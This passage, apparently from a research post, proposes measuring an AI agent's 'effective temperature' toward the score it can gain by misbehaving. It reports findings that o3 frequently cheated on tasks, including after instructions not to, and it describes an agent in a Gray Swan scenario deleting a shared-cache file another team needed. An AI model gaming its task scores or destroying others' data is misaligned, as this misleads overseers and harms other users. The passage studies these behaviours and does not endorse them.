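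Some earlier work looked at tasks one by one. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports results for four scenarios and finds OpenAI's o3 the most prone to cheat, often even after instructions not to. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluators first looked for suspiciously high scores among o3's runs on a set of AI research tasks. They found cheating in three families of task, then read every run in those families and found many more cases that the score search had missed, because many attempts to cheat had failed. An estimate of effective temperature has to include failed attempts, because they show what the system chose even though they earned no advantage.

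An agent's cheating rate in each scenario would show how random its cheating is, but not its effective temperature with respect to the score it can gain. An agent that always cheats in some scenarios and never in others might be responding to the gain, or only to differences in wording. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the gain and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

One of Gray Swan's scenarios would be well suited to measuring effective temperature. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that several teams reuse, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed. An experimenter could vary the size of that file over many runs. If the agent deleted a 1,000 MB file in 12% of runs and a 3,000 MB file in 50%, the log-odds of deletion would be about −2 and 0. They would rise by 1 for every 1,000 MB, so the effective temperature would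 be 1,000 MB. The agent would also have a standing preference against deleting the file, equal to log-odds of −3 at zero size. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate for larger files, the agent would delete the 9,100 MB file in 99.8% of runs.
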